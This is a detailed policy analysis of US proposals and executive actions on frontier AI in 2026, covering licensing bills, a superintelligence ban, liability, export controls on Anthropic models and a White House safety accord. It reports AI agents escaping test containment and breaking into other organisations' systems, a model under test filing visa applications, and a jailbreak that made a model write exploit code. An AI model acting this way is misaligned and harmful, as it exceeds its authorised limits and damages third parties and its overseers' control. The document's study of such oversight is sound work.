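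The other difference is that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Enforcing a limit on growth would require an agreed measure of capability, and every measure in use today is incomplete.

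They rate SAFE the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timetable, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The July version of FRONTIER is hardly faster. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if that licence came on the day the rules were due, developers would have until about 18 months after enactment to hire one, and the first report could come six months later. The emergency powers in both bills would start much earlier.

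### The Energy Department's testing programme

An older bill would have the government test models but not decide what to do about the results. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Hawley had by then taken a visible role on AI regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). The bill would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that maintain American nuclear weapons. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data or weights on request.

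A company that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day, but one that took part could still release its model after an alarming result. The programme would mainly gather evidence for a later law, since the Energy Secretary would have to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight. Its penalties apply only to released models, which is the gap Kwon and Casper pointed out.

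### The Senate's duty of care and the 45-day bill

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which follows a Reuters report. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. A court or regulator decides, usually afterwards, whether the company did what a careful developer would have done. Because the duty doesn't specify which tests to run, it can keep up with the technology, but exactly what it requires will be unclear until there have been some cases.

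The talks then stalled. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote on 9 October that a deal seemed a long way off on the reported bill from John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. By December, the bill was not among the three serious bills in Transformer's comparison. Meanwhile, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had published her own principles for a federal role in AI testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

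A narrower bill also failed. It would have given reviewers access to models 45 days before release, but Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs that committee, blocked it. President Trump's executive order had already invited companies to offer access 30 days before release, so the bill's main change would have been to make early access mandatory.

### One model under each bill

Larkfield, the invented developer, has grown and is now "very large" under the FRONTIER Act, because over the past three years it has earned $8 billion and spent $14 billion on AI. It trains a model called Tern with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. On 1 April its staff start using Tern to write research code, and they plan to sell it from 1 June. On 4 May a test shows that Tern can break into hospital networks without help. This example assumes that each bill is fully in force.

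Under the July FRONTIER text, Larkfield already has a registration, a published framework and a verifier. The verifier sees the test result and decides on 5 May that its last favourable report no longer holds. It has seven days to inform Larkfield and the government, and does so on 12 May. Larkfield has until 19 May to reply, and the verifier has until 26 May to judge the reply. Larkfield must send both documents to the Under Secretary by 2 June, the day after Tern goes on sale. If the verifier thinks catastrophe is imminent, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can stop the release. If it thinks the danger is serious but not imminent, Larkfield can sell Tern on schedule. Under Trahan's revision, a state could add its own requirement, such as that Larkfield fix the fault before release.

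MONITOR is simpler for the public and harder for Larkfield, which cannot sell Tern on 1 June without approval. But the approval covers release, so Tern may already have spent two months writing code inside the company by then. Under SAFE, government evaluators test Tern before 1 April. They could well find the hospital problem a month before Larkfield did, and Tern would have to meet the federal standard before staff could use it. CAISI could also require people to review the research code Tern writes.

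Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, Larkfield would give Tern to the Energy Department, whose testers would confirm and record the result, and the sale would go ahead. The bill that Cruz blocked would have given reviewers access from 17 April, more than two weeks before Larkfield's own discovery, but access alone would not have let them stop the sale. A duty of care would matter most if Larkfield sold Tern unchanged and a criminal then used it against a hospital, because the result of 4 May would be strong evidence of carelessness.

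### The dispute over preemption

The Great American AI Act would have preempted many state AI laws for three years, meaning that federal law would have displaced them. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call (2026) that the draft turned the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought preemption made it worse than nothing. Industry and labour groups also objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

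The sponsors narrowed the clause for the July bill, and some critics changed their minds. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new one, according to Capitol Releases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was more guarded.

The July clause is narrower than the earlier version, but it still covers the state laws that matter most for frontier models. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The ban on state audit rules also covers any requirement for state approval before release. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI and their protections for children. Attorneys general who opted in would receive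 companies' reports and could sue under the federal law. The July version drops the three-year limit, so its restrictions would last longer.

The clause could also leave a gap, because it has no starting date of its own and would presumably apply from enactment, whereas large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. Existing state duties might lapse in the meantime, depending on what the word "new" means. If it means obligations that a state adds later, SB 53 survives, but if it means anything beyond the federal requirements, parts of SB 53 could become unenforceable before their replacements exist. On either reading, California probably could not adopt the independent testing and wider incident reporting that Governor Newsom's administration recommended in November.

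Supporters of preemption argue that a company should not have to obey fifty different sets of rules. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the July bill's "clear, uniform" standards. The problem is small now because the three state laws are nearly alike, and a company can meet all their deadlines by meeting the shortest. It would become serious if states imposed conflicting requirements, for example if one required a company to publish test results that another ordered it to keep secret. Congress could forbid such conflicts without forbidding stricter rules. Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling", and by December none of the three bills preempted stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

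### China, speed and unwilling companies

The usual objection to requiring approval before release is that American companies would wait for officials while Chinese ones kept releasing models. If every review takes 60 days and reviewers keep up, each American model reaches customers 60 days later, but the interval between models stays the same, so the lead over a Chinese rival in products on sale shrinks only once, by two months. If reviewers fall behind, the lead shrinks further with every release.

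A rule about release also lets a company use its newest model in its own research, so it hurts sales more than technical progress. SAFE would hurt both more, because its tests come before internal use and CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow. The argument about China is therefore stronger against SAFE than against MONITOR. It is weak against the July FRONTIER text, under which a company does not have to wait for anyone unless the Secretary intervenes.

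The FRONTIER Act covers any company operating in American or foreign commerce that meets its thresholds, so a Chinese developer that sold access to a frontier model in the United States would legally have the same duties as an American one. Those duties would be harder to enforce against a foreign developer, especially if Americans can download its model.

People who worry about speed often prefer voluntary testing because it can start at once, and companies may share more with officials who cannot fine them. But a voluntary scheme covers only companies that agree to it, and they can leave when it becomes expensive. If four developers each give reviewers 45 days and a fifth gives none, the fifth reaches the market six weeks sooner, and the other four have a reason to stop cooperating. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomed the industry's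 suggestion of independent monitors inside AI companies but argued that only legislation could make all companies accept them. This argument is stronger, at least for the few developers with the most capable models, because the company that most needs an outside check may well refuse it.

A company that supports legislation may still disagree with safety advocates about how strict it should be. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates attacked it.

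### Prospects in the next Congress

None of these bills has become law, and those already introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, as will the Kill Switch Act. In October some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the last weeks of this Congress to push through a bill of their own choosing, and Hashim and Irwin named the July FRONTIER Act as a candidate. Trahan has since moved to a version that Obernolte has not joined, though she says they are still talking.

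SAFE is the only one of the three current bills with sponsors from both parties, though only one of its sponsors is a Republican. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text from experts and the committees that would handle it. If they don't introduce SAFE in the next four weeks, they will have to introduce it in the new Congress, where Trahan and Schiff will have to reintroduce theirs.

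## Proposals to ban development or make companies liable

The bills to test or license frontier models depend on somebody supervising a developer's safety work. Bans and liability depend on this much less. A ban forbids a company to build certain systems, however careful it is, while liability lets the company build them but makes it pay for the harm they cause.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act prohibits

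Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or one that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

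The sponsors seem to have narrowed the first definition before they introduced the bill. The definition in an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording could have applied to models already on sale.

The bill would also ban systems that fall well short of superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even for internal use. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the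 ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify its own functions.

Work on advanced AI would stop immediately, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Stan reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

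Meeting those conditions could take years. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after its founding law passed in 2002, but it mostly merged existing agencies. An AI department would have to hire many of its experts from the companies it regulates or compete with those companies for them. Congress could prolong the pause by refusing to fund staff, and an administration that disliked the pause could hire quickly and issue lenient rules to end it.

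People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves the company.

### The sponsors' argument from the summer's breaches

Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models and complains that all three had promised to stop or delay work if their models became too capable for their safeguards. Casar calls the technology "less regulated than the average food truck". Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and that companies whose leaders admit they are losing control should not build anything more advanced.

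Some industry employees agree. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes supporting statements from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz thinks the current course will most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

The breaches are good evidence that companies were running agents they could not keep track of, but weaker evidence for a permanent ban, because working monitors and a properly closed internet connection would probably have prevented most of them. The sponsors' case also depends on the claim that control gets harder as models become more capable, so that a failure like July's could one day be impossible to reverse. Waiting for proof is reckless if that claim is true, but if it is false, the ban would give up large benefits for little added safety. Casar says the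 bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs.

Some people who share the sponsors' worries oppose the bill or have not endorsed it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who in 2023 urged the Senate to create an AI agency, still wants one and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he rejects a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

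A fixed delay for safety reviews reduces American developers' lead once, but under a permanent unilateral ban a foreign rival would eventually overtake them, however large the lead was. The bill directs the government to seek an international ban and to use export controls to slow development abroad. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Supporters can reply that building a superintelligence first is no advantage if nobody can control it. President Trump takes the opposite view, and told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

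### Whether the ban covers models already in use

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both are on the bill's list of banned traits. A company could argue about whether its model "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill doesn't qualify "automate" that way.

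The objection looks correct on the wording. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI would struggle to deny that the model can hack into computers. Almost any chatbot can deceive a person if told to. The ban on possession goes further because, read literally, it covers anyone who keeps a downloaded model with one of the traits, and perhaps Hugging Face, which stores such models for other people.

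The sponsors may have intended some of this. Under the plan they announced, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and destruction would apply only to superintelligence itself, so they apparently expected developers to alter some models and keep them. But removing a capability is difficult, because a model that can find security flaws for a defender can usually find them for an attacker. To reconstruct the breach, Hugging Face needed a model that would process attack code.

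The legal argument for banning early warning signs is sound. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban on artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people at most intellectual work) comes too late if it defines the forbidden system by the catastrophe it causes. It argues that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete precursors, and it calls for precise thresholds. The Sanders-Casar bill does ban precursors, but its phrase "greatly accelerate" is imprecise. Its second definition of superintelligence is worse, because no laboratory could safely test whether a system can disempower humanity.

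The same essay favours strict liability, which holds violators responsible regardless of intent or care. Reason objects that the bill is already too harsh because its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, so a research director could go to prison for training a model after colleagues warned that it would probably show a banned trait, even if the director didn't want that result. Under strict liability, the director would be liable even without the warning. Strict liability might be fair for a precise limit on computing power, which a company can measure in advance, but not for a trait that may appear unexpectedly during training.

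### Casar's narrower ban on AI that builds better AI

In November Casar began promoting a smaller bill that would target recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. Casar posted "Ban RSI" the day after METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

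Casar then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against RSI would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) gives that hope some basis, noting that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, have already found common cause against data centres. A narrower bill would also have better prospects than the full ban, which Fortune reported faced long odds in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

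When asked how the narrower ban would work, Casar referred to the larger bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. This leaves largely unclear how much AI involvement in research would be banned. A model might suggest lines of code that an engineer accepts or rejects, run hundreds of experiments overnight for a researcher to review, or design, train and approve its successor without anyone's involvement. A ban on only the last of these would be fairly clear, but a company could avoid it by having a person click "approve". A ban that also covered the overnight experiments would be harder to evade, but it would stop work that frontier developers now do routinely.

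An inspector would also need access to a company's internal systems to tell these arrangements apart. A narrow ban on RSI would therefore still require the supervision that a ban seems to avoid.

### How the prospect of damages could change precautions

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which usually knows the most about its own models. In October 2026 a House Democrat released draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Victims can already sue for negligence, but they generally have to prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused their loss. Legislators can make such suits easier by, for example, imposing strict liability, making the developer prove that it took care, or giving victims access to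 the developer's logs.

Larkfield, the invented developer, is about to test a model's hacking skill. The agents have a 2 per cent chance of escaping and doing $300 million of damage to other companies, so the expected damage is $6 million. A $3 million monitor would reduce the chance to 0.5 per cent and the expected damage to $1.5 million. The monitor is worth buying from society's point of view, because it would prevent $4.5 million of expected damage, which is more than it costs.

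If Larkfield never has to pay for other companies' losses, it saves $3 million by not buying the monitor. If it must always pay for them in full, buying the monitor leaves it $1.5 million better off on average. Officials don't have to tell Larkfield to buy a monitor or which one to choose. A fixed daily fine can't create this incentive as precisely, because it doesn't vary with the damage.

Liability can also work through insurers. An insurer that expects to pay for escapes from Larkfield's sandbox has a reason to inspect the sandbox and to charge more if it is badly built. The inspection is useful even if nobody sues.

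### Why the threat of damages may be too weak

If victims could trace the damage to Larkfield only half the time, the monitor would save the company $2.25 million in expected payments. That is less than the monitor costs, so Larkfield would do better without it. Proving who caused the harm is often hard, as Bengio and colleagues warn. A hospital attacked by an agent might not know which model the agent ran on, let alone which decision in training caused the attack.

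Hugging Face would not have to prove whose agents were responsible, because OpenAI has admitted that its agents were. It would mainly have to show that OpenAI was careless, and it could cite the missing monitors and the decision to continue the run of 27 June as evidence. But a greater risk of lawsuits also gives companies more reason to keep breaches quiet. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, so they could not have sued if it had stayed silent. A legal duty to notify victims would reduce this problem, provided that companies stood to lose more by hiding a breach than by admitting it.

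Some harms would also cost more than any company could pay. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and its developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. The expected damage is $100 million, but the developer's expected payment is only $5 million. Spending $20 million to remove the risk would lose the developer money, even though it would prevent $100 million in expected damage. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance can raise the amount available to victims, but no insurer is likely to cover a trillion-dollar loss. Liability is therefore better suited to breaches like those of July than to the catastrophes that worry the ban's sponsors.

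Courts are also slow. If Larkfield can earn 10 per cent a year on its money and pays damages six years after an escape, the $4.5 million that the monitor would save is worth only about $2.5 million today. That delay alone makes the monitor a bad purchase, unless the court adds interest. Six years is also several generations of models, so a judgment may concern a kind of system that is no longer in use. Executives who expect to leave before then have even less reason to care about the damages.

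### Prison for executives and engineers

Criminal penalties could partly make up for the limits of financial liability. A bankrupt company can't pay a trillion dollars, but its chief executive can still go to prison and can't pass that penalty on to shareholders. Arthur Goldstuck, who heads the South African research firm World Wide Worx, told Mawson that the only workable guardrails "come with serious consequences, like jail time".

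Prosecutors would have difficulty finding a person who knew enough to be guilty. At OpenAI, different people dealt with the warnings of May, June and July, and each group saw only part of the problem. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what one person understood. Anyone who feared prosecution would also have good reason not to write their doubts down, which would damage the records that investigators, insurers and victims need. The prison term in the FRONTIER Act avoids much of the difficulty of proving what someone knew, because it applies to people who wilfully defy a government order, and the order records what they were told to do.

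Prosecutors and regulators can act without a new criminal law. California Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office is investigating OpenAI, said that developers have a legal responsibility to ensure their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks, including during testing. No court has yet confirmed his view in a case like the Hugging Face breach.

### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

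On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

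Although the non-profits' lawsuit is private, it resembles the Sanders-Casar ban more than a claim for damages. California's unfair-competition law lets private plaintiffs ask a court to stop a practice or return money, but not to award damages. The non-profits therefore don't have to estimate the monetary damage from a catastrophe or wait for one to happen.

Under this law, private plaintiffs must also have lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing that it diverted its own resources to respond to the practice, which may help the plaintiffs. The companies will probably argue that California chose to regulate frontier development through SB 53 rather than forbid it. The plaintiffs can reply that regulating an activity does not make every way of doing it fair. The leaders' warnings are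 embarrassing for the defendants, but warnings about future models do not prove that building the present ones is unlawful.

The case was just over three weeks old in early December. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a lawsuit, so a decision on whether development must stop is probably a long way off. The suit could affect the companies earlier if the court rejects their first attempts to have it dismissed, because the plaintiffs could then demand internal documents about how the companies judged the risks.

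## The White House: export controls, a voluntary accord and outside auditors

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter under a 2018 export law that forced two new Anthropic models offline for almost three weeks. The bills in Congress and the lawsuit in San Francisco have not yet stopped anyone from selling a model. Since June, the White House has relied mostly on requests, a signed pledge and a set of deadlines, none of which Congress has voted on.

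### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy filters, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. The government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

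Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. The order also covered its foreign employees in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

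Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" Fable 5 by wording requests in a way that got around its safeguards. Amazon researchers had done this to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including older and weaker Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, taking Fable 5 offline did little to hinder attackers. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it had a strong interest in getting the model back online.

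Defenders lost access too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies around the world whose cyber capabilities suffered when the models became unavailable.

### How an export law came to cover a chatbot

Export controls normally apply to goods and technical knowledge that leave the country. They also cover "deemed exports", in which somebody gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The Commerce Department can use an "is-informed" letter to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for exports the published rules would otherwise allow. It has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never on this scale, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

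Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

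Lutnick stretched these provisions in several ways. He treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas the department had previously applied that term only to a model's weights or source code. He also treated use of the model over the internet as an export, although the department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had concluded that remote access to software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department had no such power. Lutnick also applied a rule about spies from a few countries to all foreigners.

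A congressional letter of 18 June asked the department to identify every authority it was relying on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down. The government lifted the controls soon afterwards, which probably left the court little to decide. Unless a judge rejects the department's reading of the law in another case, a future secretary can rely on that reading again.

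### What Anthropic did to end the controls

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick partly relented. On 26 June he let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and let its foreign employees work on the model. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was back on sale on 1 July.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out what the company did in the meantime. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, at the cost of flagging more harmless coding requests. It also made four commitments to the government:

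1. early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, with Anthropic staff to help the evaluators;
2. prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
3. staff and computing power for joint security research;
4. work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic had already been working with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, but the classifier was new, and its timing leaves little doubt that the order caused it. The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". There is therefore better evidence that the order changed what a company does than there is for most of the other rules and proposals so far.

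The gain in safety is less clear. Anthropic says the government made it block something that other models on the market could still do. The order also did not change how Anthropic tested its models. Mythos 5 was one of the models involved in the three break-ins that the company disclosed on 30 July.

Anthropic may have been unusually easy to pressure. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a government that could switch off its best product at any time would have worried investors. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, so the administration had apparently asked before it gave an order.

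### Federal testing before release

Ten days before the order, on 2 June, President Trump had set up a milder system by executive order. It invited developers to offer 30 days of early access but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes. It also created a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls the June order "a full circle" because Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

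The action against Anthropic made the invitation seem less voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. OpenAI had shown officials what its models could do and limited the release at their request, calling this a "short-term step" towards a repeatable process. No statute required it to agree, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's models offline, so refusing must have looked risky.

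Early testing did not prevent the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic says that the U.S. government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped its staff attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. The U.S. government still blocked the model three days after its release, because nobody had agreed beforehand on how bad a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. If one narrow jailbreak is enough for a recall, hardly any model could stay on sale.

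Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily other people could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. Companies that sell models are not ideal authors for such a scale, but officials had no scale of their own when they acted.

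A larger gap in federal testing is that it examines the model and not the laboratory. About two weeks after OpenAI's limited release, agents running partly on GPT-5.6 Sol broke into Hugging Face. A preview of the models' abilities could have warned officials that such an attack was possible, but they would have had to ask how OpenAI contained its tests to learn that it was likely.

### The accord of 29 September

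After the summer's breaches, Trump invited technology executives to the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them. The title overstates what the accord contains, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. He ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day.

Six executives signed the accord: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX), Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list, although Amazon's researchers had set off the June dispute.

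The accord describes four "layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail. Each company promises to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
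2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls are "operating as intended";
4. give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this, receiving the reports and ensuring that the company fixes what they reveal.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

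The promise about hacking is strong. It has no exception for testing, unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, and taken literally, it guarantees a result that at least three of the signatories had recently failed to achieve. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone had by then disclosed four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems. The second promise would matter most at a company whose managers ignore bad news. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that people inside OpenAI had warned about safety months before the first break-ins, and that executives had dismissed the warnings.

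The audit promise is weaker than it appears because the accord's auditor, like the FRONTIER Act's yearly auditor, would check whether a company's controls work as designed, not whether the design is good enough. A monitor designed to alert staff within 24 hours of an escape would pass if it always did so, even though OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face in about half that time.

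The accord sets no penalty for a breach, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception. It could bring a similar case against a signatory that advertised an outside audit it had never commissioned, but probably not against one that admitted it had not hired an auditor.

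Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to oversee the government's response. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, as its other leading figure. Ferguson is one of three vice chairs, so the task force has a member who could bring a deception case.

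The task force first acted after an incident at Anthropic in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model under test had submitted visa applications. It told AI companies to report any "rogue" behaviour and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility", but they did not specify a deadline for notification or a punishment for missing it.

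Even so, the request is broader than any state reporting law in force. A stray visa application, which injures nobody, would almost certainly not count as a critical safety incident in California. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and another vice chair, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

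The charter that the task force adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

### The deadline for hiring auditors

The accord had no dates until the task force and the six companies agreed on them on 3 December. The commitments and dates below come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

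| Deadline | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a test or a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
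| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check that the company is complying | What happens if the committee does not meet |

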